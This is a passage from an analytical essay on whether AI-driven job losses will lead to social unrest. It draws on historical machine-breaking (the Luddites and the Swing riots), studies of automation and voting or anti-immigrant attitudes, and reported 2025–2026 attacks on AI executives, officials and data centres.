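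Other scholars, such as Charles Tilly, John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, object that grievances are too common to explain rebellions, which are rare. They ask instead whether aggrieved people can organise and whether they have an opportunity to act. The economist Mancur Olson had explained why organisation is difficult. Somebody who joins a revolt runs the risk of prison, but if it succeeds she will benefit whether she joined or not. If *p* is the amount by which her own participation raises the chance of success, *B* her benefit from success and *C* the cost to her of taking part, she has a selfish reason to join only if

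*pB* > *C*.

In a movement of thousands, one more person has almost no chance of changing the outcome, so people need another reason to join, such as loyalty to workmates who are also going. David Snyder and Charles Tilly tested whether hardship explained collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960. They found that the violence did not follow changes in prices and production, and that struggles for national power and government repression explained it better.

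These accounts lead to different forecasts for AI. Unrest should grow with the number of disappointed people if it depends on relative deprivation. But if it depends on organisation, millions could lose out without protesting, because applicants whom nobody hires have no workmates to organise with.

### The Luddites

In March 1811, framework knitters near Nottingham began breaking the machines they used to make stockings, and within about a year they had destroyed roughly a thousand. They claimed to follow a General Ludd, who probably never existed. In 1812 the movement spread to Lancashire, where weavers attacked power looms, and to Yorkshire, where men called croppers attacked machines that finished woollen cloth.

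Hardship played a part, since the war with France had closed export markets and bread was expensive. But it does not explain who rebelled. The croppers were among the best-paid workers in the cloth trade, while farm labourers in southern England, who were much poorer, stayed mostly quiet for years. Loss of status fits the croppers better, because they had served long apprenticeships and the new machines let employers replace them with less skilled men. In Nottinghamshire the machines were not new. Knitters there objected to employers who used them to make shoddy goods, hired untrained workers and cut pay, and they often spared the frames of employers who kept to the customary rates. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

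The Luddites were also well organised. The croppers had a strong union, although unions were illegal, and neighbours kept their secrets despite large rewards for informers. They had also tried lawful means, but Parliament repealed the old laws against some of the cloth-finishing machines in 1809, and the House of Lords rejected a bill to protect the knitters in 1812.

The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Luddites murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. The uprising frightened the government but did not come close to overthrowing it, and the machines spread.

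### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers had their own uprising in 1830, named after the mythical Captain Swing, whose name they signed on threatening letters. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) describe it as the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties. Labourers had traditionally spent the winter beating grain from its husks by hand, which provided up to half of their income in those months. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of five. Rioters attacked 514 of these machines in the second half of 1830.

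The rioters attacked the machines, but this does not prove that the machines caused the riots. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium could also have contributed. To find out how much the machines contributed, Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, and added machines recorded in official surveys of agriculture. Among the 9,674 parishes they compared, at least one riot took place in 26.1% of those with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

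This comparison could still mislead. Farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Or some other feature of a parish might have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which influenced where farmers had machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Before 1830, parishes with more clay did not have less unrest than others. They also did not differ noticeably in population density or spending on the poor.

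Economists call soil an instrumental variable in this design. With other differences held constant, a parish entirely on clay had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with no clay, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through the machines, then the effect of one machine was

−0.218 / −0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots.

Also allowing for regional differences gives an estimate of 6.6. When Caprettini and Voth simply compared parishes with and without machines, holding other differences constant, each machine was associated with only about 0.4 extra riots. They think that figure is too low, partly because many machines did not appear in the newspapers.

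But machines missing from the records also make the soil-based estimate of six riots per machine too high. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, there were about nine machines for each one recorded, and each machine caused about 0.7 riots. The estimate of six is therefore much less certain than the finding that the machines caused unrest.

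The same data help to compare the three accounts of rebellion. In line with relative deprivation, winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, while summer unemployment did not differ. Machines were also associated with more riots where landowners had enclosed most of the common land, so that labourers could no longer graze a cow or a few sheep there. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the rest. Caprettini and Voth suggest that labourers in those parishes could leave for other work. They regard these comparisons as tentative, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups.

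Whether labourers acted on their grievance about the machines also depended on organisation and opportunity. Riots were more common in densely populated parishes and in those near Elham in Kent, where the unrest started and news of it first spread. They were also more common in parishes that had probably sent more men to fight Napoleon, which suggests that former soldiers played a part.

In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth concludes that governments need good welfare systems to prevent unrest when technology destroys jobs. This is plausible, and the Brazilian evidence on unemployment benefits and crime points the same way, but his own study did not test it. England already had poor relief in 1830, and Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to measure how much discontent with it contributed to the riots.

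It is debatable whether English society failed to absorb the shock. The rioters burned barns and destroyed a great deal of other property but killed nobody. The courts passed 252 death sentences, and the authorities carried out 19 of them. Two years later, without a revolution, Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which gave more men the vote. Caprettini and Voth cite researchers who credit the riots with helping to bring about reform.

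Caprettini and Voth also explain why later waves of automation caused less violence. Threshing was the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties, and threshing machines created no new skilled jobs to replace it. Telephone operators and secretaries were a small part of the workforce and lost their jobs gradually. AI has so far affected hiring gradually too. But if Amodei is right that AI will take over many office occupations at once, threshing will become the better comparison.

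### Robots and the radical right

People who can vote have an easier way to protest than arson. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied how industrial robots affected voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

They could not simply look at people's current jobs. A welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would look safe from robots, although they had already changed his life. Anelli and colleagues instead estimated which jobs a person of his age, sex, education and region would probably have held before robots spread. His exposure is then roughly

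For each job, the measure multiplies a person's chance of holding it by how easily machines can do it. It then adds up the results for all jobs and multiplies the total by the pace of robot adoption in the person's country that year.

Suppose a man had a 40% chance of factory work, which scores 0.8 for how easily machines can do it, and a 60% chance of shop work, which scores 0.3. The sum in brackets is (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.5. His exposure is high if his country is installing robots quickly and low if it is not, whatever his current job.

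The three researchers' university, Bocconi, reports that people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. This is a large effect, because average support for these parties was about 5%. In northern France in 2002, where exposure was very unequal, the gap between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points. The great majority of exposed people still did not vote for the radical right.

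The result held when Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and a sense of threatened status, so status loss cannot be the whole explanation. Robots may still have part of their effect by making people feel their status is threatened. If so, controlling for that feeling understates the total effect of robots.

Voting is not bad conduct in itself, and elections are one way a society deals with discontent. A vote counts towards premise 3 only if the winners go on to harm people who had nothing to do with the robots, or weaken the courts and elections that might stop them.

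It is also unclear why people who lost out to machines would turn to the right. *Climate of Hate*, a study of far-right voting and hate crime in Germany, cites research finding that unemployed Germans in 1932 tended to vote for extreme parties, including both the Nazis and the Communists. Whether workers are organised may explain which way they turn. Stanig told PsyPost that he and his colleagues suspected the decline of trade unions was part of the reason for the turn to the right. Anelli and other researchers later found that between 2002 and 2018 union membership did fall in European regions more exposed to robots, mainly because employment moved to industries where unions had always been weak. This fits Stanig's suspicion but does not show that stronger unions would have changed how people voted.

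### Who gets the blame

The Luddites and the Swing rioters mostly attacked machines and their owners' property, but modern voters often blame other people. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz, reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven of the studies used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation was worse for workers also tended to have more negative views of immigrants. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* reports that this remained true after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and for worries about other threats to jobs, such as companies moving work abroad.

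Such a correlation could arise because some people are more anxious about everything. The last study, an experiment, is therefore more informative. Participants imagined a company that had to cut costs and decided what percentage of each kind of worker to dismiss. They chose to dismiss a larger share of the immigrants when the company was replacing people with technology than when it was restructuring. These participants had not lost anything themselves. If the result applies to real managers, automation could harm immigrants twice, first when companies choose whom to dismiss and again when other displaced workers blame them.

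*Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (Buzzelli, 2023) found that people in six rich countries who lose from automation wrongly blame migrants for their economic worries. Buzzelli interprets this as a reaction to status loss. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people in three studies how many jobs automation threatened, and they did not change their minds about immigration or trade. This suggests that the mistake does not come only from ignorance.

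The opposite prediction is that robots will bring people together, because a Christian and a Muslim have more in common with each other than either has with a machine. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested this in six studies with 3,312 people in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* In one, 323 Americans read an article that said robots were taking over human jobs or one that dismissed robots as a fad. Those who read that robots were taking over reported anxiety about 12% of the groups on a short list, such as immigrants and people of another religion, compared with 17% among the other readers. They also rejected fewer of these groups as neighbours, 0.38 out of four compared with 0.59. In a later study, white participants who had been reminded of robots divided wages more equally between white and minority workers in an economic game.

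The effects in the newspaper experiment are small and only just statistically significant. Jackson and colleagues also found in a survey that people who were more anxious about robots were less anxious about other human groups. This is weak support because, before part of the analysis, they subtracted each person's average answer from each of that person's answers. Someone who rates robots above her own average must rate something else below it, so the subtraction alone can produce a negative relationship.

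According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, the same researchers found high levels of prejudice in the countries that were automating fastest. Their explanation is that people feel solidarity when they picture a robot taking a human's place. When unemployment instead rises gradually because firms do not replace people who leave, the cause is hard to see, and people turn on competitors for the remaining jobs. The slowdown in entry-level hiring since 2022 looks much more like this second situation. A language model also has no body, so nobody sees it take a worker's place. If AI continues to reduce hiring in this way, scapegoating is more likely than solidarity.

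Politicians will have some influence over whom people blame. For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026), Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and sorted them by what they expected AI to do to companies, consumers and workers. The largest group, 37.5%, expected companies to profit while AI replaced workers, lowered wages and made products worse and more expensive. Another 33.5% thought AI would make workers better at their jobs. The rest were unsure or expected little change.

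Those who expected AI to replace workers were more likely than the optimists to support taxing and regulating AI. But they were also more likely to support cuts in immigration, which would not slow AI down. In the United States they leaned towards Donald Trump in the 2020 election, and in Canada towards the left-wing New Democratic Party, so the same fear could help either the right or the left. Borwein and colleagues note that the Trump administration has since allied itself with the large AI companies, and think Republicans may direct their voters' anxiety towards immigrants again.

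They also give reasons why AI itself may become a political target, as robots never did. AI threatens educated and well-paid people as well as factory workers, and parties have learned from the backlash against free trade that such an issue can win many votes. Educated workers tend to be culturally liberal, so attacks on immigrants may appeal to them less.

### What people do when they hear that AI will take jobs

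Researchers have begun to test how AI in particular affects political attitudes. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) starts with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most respondents thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created, and those who did were less satisfied with democracy and less involved in political questions about technology, even after the researchers accounted for other political and social differences.

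They then ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces human labour, and others about one in which it creates jobs. Those who read about replacement expressed less trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. It is unclear how much the gloomy message discouraged people and how much the hopeful one encouraged them, because the experiments only compared the two. The researchers told the University of Vienna that they had not studied the psychological mechanism. People may withdraw because they feel powerless, or because they think politicians have already sided with the companies.

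Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closer to measuring political action. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by an invented politician that was optimistic about AI and automation, pessimistic, or balanced. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three real petitions on Change.org. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The table gives the change, in percentage points, that each statement caused.

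| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but only the optimistic and balanced statements had this effect. The pessimistic statement, which a politician who wanted to stir up anger would use, made people want the government to act but did not change their willingness to sign a petition. On average, the statements drew people towards the balanced petition and away from the extremes. However, they increased polarisation among the people whose reactions matter most for premise 3, those who were not in work or education and those whose occupations were highly exposed to AI.

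About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again, and those who had read different statements no longer differed in the policies they wanted. Signing a petition is also a very mild form of protest, and only about 3% of the sample went to the website and signed.

Telling people that job losses are close does little either. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults a text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. Three groups read that this would happen by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that support for retraining, a basic income and other policies hardly changed. Only the 2060 date significantly increased people's worry about losing their jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that participants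 found it more believable than the earlier dates. If so, the experiment measured how people react to a forecast they doubt, and they might react differently once they saw colleagues lose their jobs.

In an April 2026 poll of 2,000 British adults, 22% said that AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Among 1,000 university students, the figure was 34%. These respondents were predicting unrest, not saying that they would take part. Most workers (55%) were not worried about AI replacing their own job, and people who think that only others will suffer have less reason to take part. Even so, such predictions could help cause unrest, in the way Jedlička describes, if they led officials into elite panic.

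The survey does show one element of relative deprivation. Of the public, 65% expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected them to be shared fairly. If AI brings great wealth, many people will already believe that somebody has taken their share. But 66% also wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and 53% supported a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. A democratic government could meet these demands, and doing so would remove part of the grievance.

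### Messages compared with real losses

Together, the experiments on AI suggest that people who hear about job losses are more likely to withdraw from politics than to revolt. But the participants only read a paragraph about AI and went back to their jobs afterwards, whereas the Swing rioters had lost much of their winter income.

Studies of people actually affected by machines show signs of both withdrawal and revolt. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of their research on robots, found that people more exposed to robots had less confidence in their ability to influence politics and were also more likely to vote for nationalist and radical-right parties. Someone can feel powerless and still vote for a party that promises to overturn the system, since voting takes little effort and no organisation.

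Whether economic loss leads to unrest or apathy may depend on timing. Most Luddites still had a trade when they rose up, along with workmates, a union and something left to defend. The unemployed of Marienthal had time but none of these, and they became apathetic. If this contrast holds generally, the greatest risk of organised unrest will come from people who expect to lose their work soon and still see each other every day, rather than from people who lost it years ago. Two cases cannot establish such a rule, but it would explain why unemployment figures are a poor guide to when riots happen. It would also make universities worth watching, because students who fear for their careers live close together and have time to organise.

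Averages are also a poor guide to violence. During the Swing riots, 86% of English and Welsh parishes recorded no incident, and a survey of typical labourers might have found mostly resignation. If a message makes thousands of people slightly less willing to sign a petition but convinces five that they must burn something down, an experiment will detect only the drop in signatures. The people who attacked AI companies and officials in 2026 were far too few to show up in any opinion poll.

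## Attacks on AI companies, officials and data centres

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence that displaced workers are turning violent against AI. Some of the attacks could have killed people, but hardly any of the attackers whose motives are known were complaining about lost work. Most were angry about local building projects or about surveillance and war, and one apparently feared that AI would wipe out humanity.

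### Two attacks in one week

Shortly before one in the morning on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Data centres are the large computing sites on which AI runs. Five days before the shooting, a city commission had cleared the way for a $500 million one in Gibson's district. Gibson had publicly supported it, while residents had objected that it would pollute the area and use a lot of water and electricity. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the police considered the shooting a targeted attack, but there was no record of an arrest by late October, and it is not known whether the attacker lived near the site.

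Four days later, a firebomb set fire to the front gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing it and then going to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly told security staff that he would burn the building down and kill anyone inside. They say he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty to federal explosives charges and to state charges that include two counts of attempted murder. Investigators found online writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), a survey of recent attacks, reports that he had also called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is charged with killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December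 2024.

### Sabotage in Europe

European attackers have mostly damaged power lines and building sites, and anarchist groups have usually claimed responsibility. In November 2025, an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre at Meudon, near Paris. The cell accused the owner, Equinix, of working with companies that develop AI surveillance and weapons for the war in Gaza and for border control. In January 2026, an attack on cables in Berlin cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. An anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe said it had wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and data centres, which use a lot of power. On 7 April, anarchist cells attacked the building site of a research centre in Pisa and electrical facilities near Bourges, in central France, that supply arms factories. They objected to the links between technology, research and war.

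Italian police had arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome a few days earlier. They suspect him of planning attacks inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people in the United States between 1978 and 1996. Lubrano reports that the suspect ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers.

Much of this activity began before the current AI boom, and AI has given groups that were already carrying out attacks a new reason to do so. The Vulkangruppe, for example, has been active since 2011 and has carried out at least 13 attacks, including one in 2024 that stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin for several days.

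The attacks on Tesla are also weak evidence about AI. In spring 2025, anarchist blogs called on readers to burn Teslas, and attackers struck dealerships in several European cities. Many people were also protesting peacefully against Elon Musk's role in the US government at the time, so an attacker might have been angry about surveillance, the environment or Musk himself. In Oregon, a man pleaded guilty in December 2026 to firebombing a Tesla dealership on 20 January 2025. Townhall's *Oregon Man Pleads Guilty to Firebombing Tesla Dealership* (2026) puts the damage at $500,000 or more but gives no motive.

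### Later incidents in 2026

Several incidents after April involved data centres, though not always as the main grievance. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) reports that the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan resigned in May, citing death threats, while a disputed data centre was under construction there. In June, the authorities disrupted a plot to kill senior officials at a martial arts event at the White House. The plotters' many grievances included data centres' water use. In July, members of the Dutch branch of Extinction Rebellion, an environmental protest group, threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data centre. They objected to its electricity use and to the power of a few very rich people.

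On 21 June, an explosion damaged an electricity substation in Mesa, Arizona, that powers a data centre. Prosecutors say a 23-year-old man caused it while trying to attach a home-made bomb. He suffered severe burns and, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026), called the emergency services. His trial is due to begin on 10 March 2027. Neither KJZZ nor FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* reports a motive, so the attack may have been unrelated to AI.

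The most common kind of damage, vandalism of surveillance cameras, is much less dramatic. By early September 2026, vandals in the United States had destroyed more than 240 Flock Safety cameras, which use AI to read number plates. The Washington Examiner's *They're firebombing CEOs and shooting at local officials* cites a Guardian investigation that found people had damaged or disabled these cameras in at least 33 apparent protests against surveillance, across 23 states.

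### How few attackers were displaced workers

The table sorts these incidents by the attackers' stated or apparent motives.

| Motive | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Local costs of data centres | Shots at Gibson's home; threats in Saline Township |
| State power, surveillance and war | Meudon, Pisa and Bourges; many of the Flock cameras |
| Damage to the environment | Berlin power cables; the Dutch protest |
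| Fear of human extinction | Firebomb at Altman's home |
| Loss of work to AI | None known |
| No motive reported | Mesa substation; Tesla dealership in Oregon |

Some anonymous members of anarchist cells may have lost jobs to AI, but they did not give this as their reason. The closest case to an attack by someone who lost a job to AI is a fire in April 2026 at a warehouse in Ontario, California, which caused an estimated $500 million in damage. Prosecutors accuse a warehouse worker, who still had his job, of starting it and say that he complained about his pay. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, thinks displaced workers might follow the same pattern, although he acknowledges that the man did not mention AI.

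Job loss came up more in what people wrote online. The Soufan Center (2025) found that calls to destroy data centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in hostile discussions. It also described how demonstrators in Nepal, whose grievances included high unemployment, corruption and inequality, set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. The site was not an AI data centre. By July 2026, the posts against data centres that the Soufan Center collected were mainly about electricity and water.

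The absence of displaced workers among the attackers is some evidence that displaced workers are not already a violent group. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI took millions of jobs, which it has not yet done.

### Grievances with nobody to blame

In April 2026, Veilleux-Lepage proposed a framework for how AI could lead to political violence even if no terrorist ever used it. He divides the grievances into three domains:

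- **The economic order.** Some people lose work or pay more for electricity, while a small number of companies and investors make most of the money.
- **State and institutional power.** Governments fail to regulate AI, or they use it for surveillance and war. Veilleux-Lepage also includes the fear of extinction here, because people who act on it believe that institutions are too slow or too close to the industry to stop the danger.
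- **Social and personal life.** People lose their sense of community or identity, or an AI system harms them or someone they love. A parent might want revenge for a child whom a chatbot had encouraged to commit suicide, for example.

The accountability gap connects the three domains. An AI system may replace a clerk without any manager having singled her out. An algorithm may reject a benefit claim under rules that its designers wrote months earlier, knowing nothing about the claimant. In both cases, the person seriously harmed cannot find the person who decided on it. Veilleux-Lepage argues that the anger then shifts to visible targets, such as a chief executive, a councillor or a data centre. Executives can pay for bodyguards, so he expects attackers to turn to local officials, who usually have no protection and whose addresses are easy to find.

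He adds that AI spreads faster than institutions can adapt, because regulators, courts, retraining schemes and welfare systems take years or decades to catch up with a new technology. People harmed in the meantime may conclude that they have no lawful recourse, and he considers this belief the most consistent precondition for a grievance turning into violence.

The framework is plausible, but the accountability gap does not explain the known attacks very well. Anyone in Indianapolis could find out who supported the data centre. If the charges against him are true, Moreno-Gama acted on a harm that had not happened yet, and the people he blamed were world-famous. His case fits Jedlička's idea that expectations can cause conflict before the technology itself does. The anarchists at Meudon named the company they were attacking and said what they thought it had done. No known attacker is reported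 to have lost a job or a benefit through an algorithm's decision and then looked for somebody to punish. Veilleux-Lepage says that he is proposing a theory and has not tested it on a representative set of cases.

His own comparison with mobile phone masts also suggests that real harm may matter less than the story people tell about it. In 2020, attackers destroyed about 90 masts in Britain after false rumours spread that the 5G network was linked to COVID-19. Veilleux-Lepage takes this as a warning, because some of the harms people attribute to AI are real. But the mast attacks also show that people can be quite certain whom to blame and still be completely wrong.

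### Hundreds of millions of grievances

Veilleux-Lepage himself raises the most obvious objection to his framework, which is that it explains violence by widespread grievances and so seems to predict far more violence than there has been. Hundreds of millions of people have the worries he describes, but when he wrote, fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on them.

Suppose 100 million people share at least one of these grievances and 20 of them carry out an attack in a given year. The chance that any one of them will attack that year is then one in five million, so knowing that someone has such a common grievance barely helps us predict whether they will become violent.

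Veilleux-Lepage replies that grievance is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of violence. Other processes, such as the influence of a small radical group, have to turn a few aggrieved people into attackers. He draws on the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, who distinguish radical opinions from radical action because most people with extreme opinions never act on them.

This reply saves the framework from contradiction but makes it less informative. His three domains are so broad that it is hard to think of a political reason for attacking an AI company that would fall outside them, so it is almost true by definition that attackers have one of these grievances. It would be more useful to explain what separates the few who attack from everyone else, but the framework relies mostly on older theories of radicalisation for that.

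The objection weakens the bad-behaviour argument more than it weakens Veilleux-Lepage's. Premises 1 to 3 hold only if the strain of the transition makes many people behave badly. Here, many people are angry or afraid, but almost all of them behave well. A pessimist can reply that 20 people are enough to make the transition dangerous if they can black out part of a city, as the Berlin attack did. That is a fair point about the damage, but this danger looks more like ordinary terrorism than like a society turning on itself.

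### Whether the violence is growing

Lubrano distinguishes between attacks on people who represent technology, which are meant to inspire others to do the same, and attacks on infrastructure, which are meant to hasten the collapse of technological society. Both aims encourage escalation, because the first succeeds only if others copy the attack and the second requires more than a brief power cut. He finds some coordination but no single international campaign. He describes a convergence in which lone attackers and small cells with different beliefs choose similar targets.

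However, he says that nobody has a proper database of such attacks, so it is impossible to tell how much of the apparent increase comes from journalists and researchers paying more attention. The closest figures he gives, from Europol, do not show a steady rise. Left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. These figures include attacks that had nothing to do with technology, and most damaged property without hurting anyone.

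In October, Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington concluded, more cautiously, that terrorism against AI is possible but that the evidence does not show a new wave of it. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) compares the record of violence against AI with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. According to Exame, McCabe classed the attacks on Gibson's and Altman's homes as terrorism but found no link between them, no organisation behind them, and no sign that independent attackers were inspiring each other. Neither attack killed anyone.

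The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. McCabe counts violence as terrorism only if the attacker intends to kill and to intimidate a wider public for a political purpose. Most of the sabotage that worries Lubrano would not meet that definition, and much of it took place in Europe, whereas McCabe wrote about the United States. Together they suggest a fairly steady tradition of sabotage in Europe and a few unconnected attacks on people in the United States.

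McCabe would change his assessment if attackers began to coordinate or copy each other's methods, or if more opponents of AI came to believe that protests and elections could not stop it. He thinks the number of people who come to find violence acceptable matters more than the number who fear AI. A poll from outside the AI debate is worrying for this reason. About a week after the killing of the UnitedHealthcare executive, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 told Emerson College that it was completely or somewhat acceptable. Saying this to a pollster is very different from shooting someone, but a potential attacker who hears it may expect public approval.

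There are also signs of scapegoating, which we would expect from surveys of automation and immigration. McCabe found that members of white supremacist groups in Michigan and Texas had put up banners and stickers that combined opposition to data centres with attacks on Jews. He did not find that these groups were organising a terrorist campaign against AI.

### Peaceful opposition is far larger

By the end of 2025, hundreds of local groups in 42 US states opposed data centres, according to the research firm Data Center Watch (Soufan Center, 2026). In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data centre in their area. Opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion between March and June 2025, by Data Center Watch's count. New York has since become the first state to pause the construction of very large data centres, and voters in Monterey Park, California,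 banned them from the city permanently. Amsterdam has banned new ones until at least 2030.

Threats are a small part of this opposition. From July 2025 to July 2026, the Soufan Center monitored posts about data centres, mainly on X and Reddit, and found hundreds with threatening language, ranging from harassment to direct threats of violence. Most direct threats were against buildings and equipment, and many of the other posts were too vague to be credible, such as a picture of a guillotine under a company's announcement. But Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the centre, said threats increasingly name the officials who approve projects, according to the Miami Herald.

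People have therefore expressed most of their anger through politics, as the cooperation argument against premise 3 predicts. McCabe gives a reason to think this keeps them peaceful. After the police killed protesters at Sharpeville in 1960 and the South African government banned the African National Congress, some Congress members concluded that peaceful politics had become impossible and formed an armed wing in 1961. American opponents of AI have no comparable reason to despair. They can speak at zoning hearings, sue, and vote against councillors, and they could take their complaints to the candidates in the November 2026 elections. The Soufan Center had worried in May that candidates who supported data centres might become targets.

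These channels do not always calm people. The shots at Gibson's home came five days after opponents of the project lost a vote. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe officials receiving threats and police arresting residents at public meetings. It is also easier to organise against a data centre than against job loss, because a data centre has an address, an approval date and neighbours who can meet. When a company stops hiring junior accountants, the people it would have hired have no hearing at which to object.

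### When the police watch lawful critics

US authorities have begun to treat hostility to AI as a possible source of terrorism. WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Gizmodo reports that a growing number of these documents appear to connect opposition to AI with potential terrorist threats. In the documents, officials warn that disruption from AI over the next five years could lead to large protests that get out of hand.

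Some of this concern is reasonable. According to SOFX, an intelligence centre in northern Virginia warned that violent anti-government extremists had already made preparations to attack data centres and other infrastructure. The FBI told WIRED that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes. After the shooting in Indianapolis, the police would be negligent to ignore threats against councillors.

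Attackers are very rare among aggrieved people, which is also a problem for Veilleux-Lepage's framework. If the police had a method that identified all 20 attackers among the 100 million aggrieved people and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the others, it would still flag about 100,000 innocent people, or 5,000 for every attacker. No method that accurate exists, and attending a meeting about a data centre is a much less reliable sign of violent intent.

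Being wrongly flagged could also make some people more dangerous. Someone who learns that the police have a file on her residents' group may stop going to meetings, or decide that the state has taken the company's side. Veilleux-Lepage cites Dieter Rucht's comparison of anti-nuclear movements, in which governments that talked to opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation. In 1977, French police killed a protester and wounded more than 100 others at the site of the Superphénix reactor, and parts of a largely peaceful movement turned to sabotage. Protest movements can radicalise for other reasons too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

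Several people who study this violence have therefore warned against monitoring AI's critics in general. Jordyn Abrams, writing in Tech Policy Press, wants the police to look only for signs of violent intent while politicians deal with the public's legitimate concerns. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* recommends looking for signs that someone is choosing a target or preparing an attack, rather than for opposition to AI. Lubrano adds that heavy-handed measures would confirm what extremists already say about technology and state control.

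No graduate is known to have attacked anything over a job lost to AI. HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* nonetheless complains that nobody treats this year's graduates, whom it calls the largest displaced group, "as a security question at all". Treating a whole year of graduates as a threat would come close to elite panic.

Veilleux-Lepage told The National (2026) that technology executives too often treat regulation as a concession to extremists. He defended New York's pause on data centre construction because the state will study the centres' effects on water and the environment during the pause and publish the results, which helps to narrow the accountability gap. Residents who know how much water a site uses, and who approved it, can raise specific objections at public hearings.

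## How people behave when AI gives them power

Public hearings restrain officials only as long as officials need something from the public. Premise 4 of the bad-behaviour argument is that those who gain power from the transition will not restrain themselves. They include company heads, ministers, generals and anyone who gets hold of a system that can do great harm. Evidence about how laid-off workers or passengers in a bombed train behave is of little use here, because people who gain power benefit from the transition and may have nobody to answer to.

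### Whether power corrupts

People who say that power corrupts may mean that holding power makes decent people worse. They may mean that power reveals what people are like, because someone who no longer has to please others can act as she always wanted to. Or they may mean that unscrupulous people seek power more than others do. Term limits make sense as a remedy if power changes people, while careful selection makes sense if the wrong people seek it.

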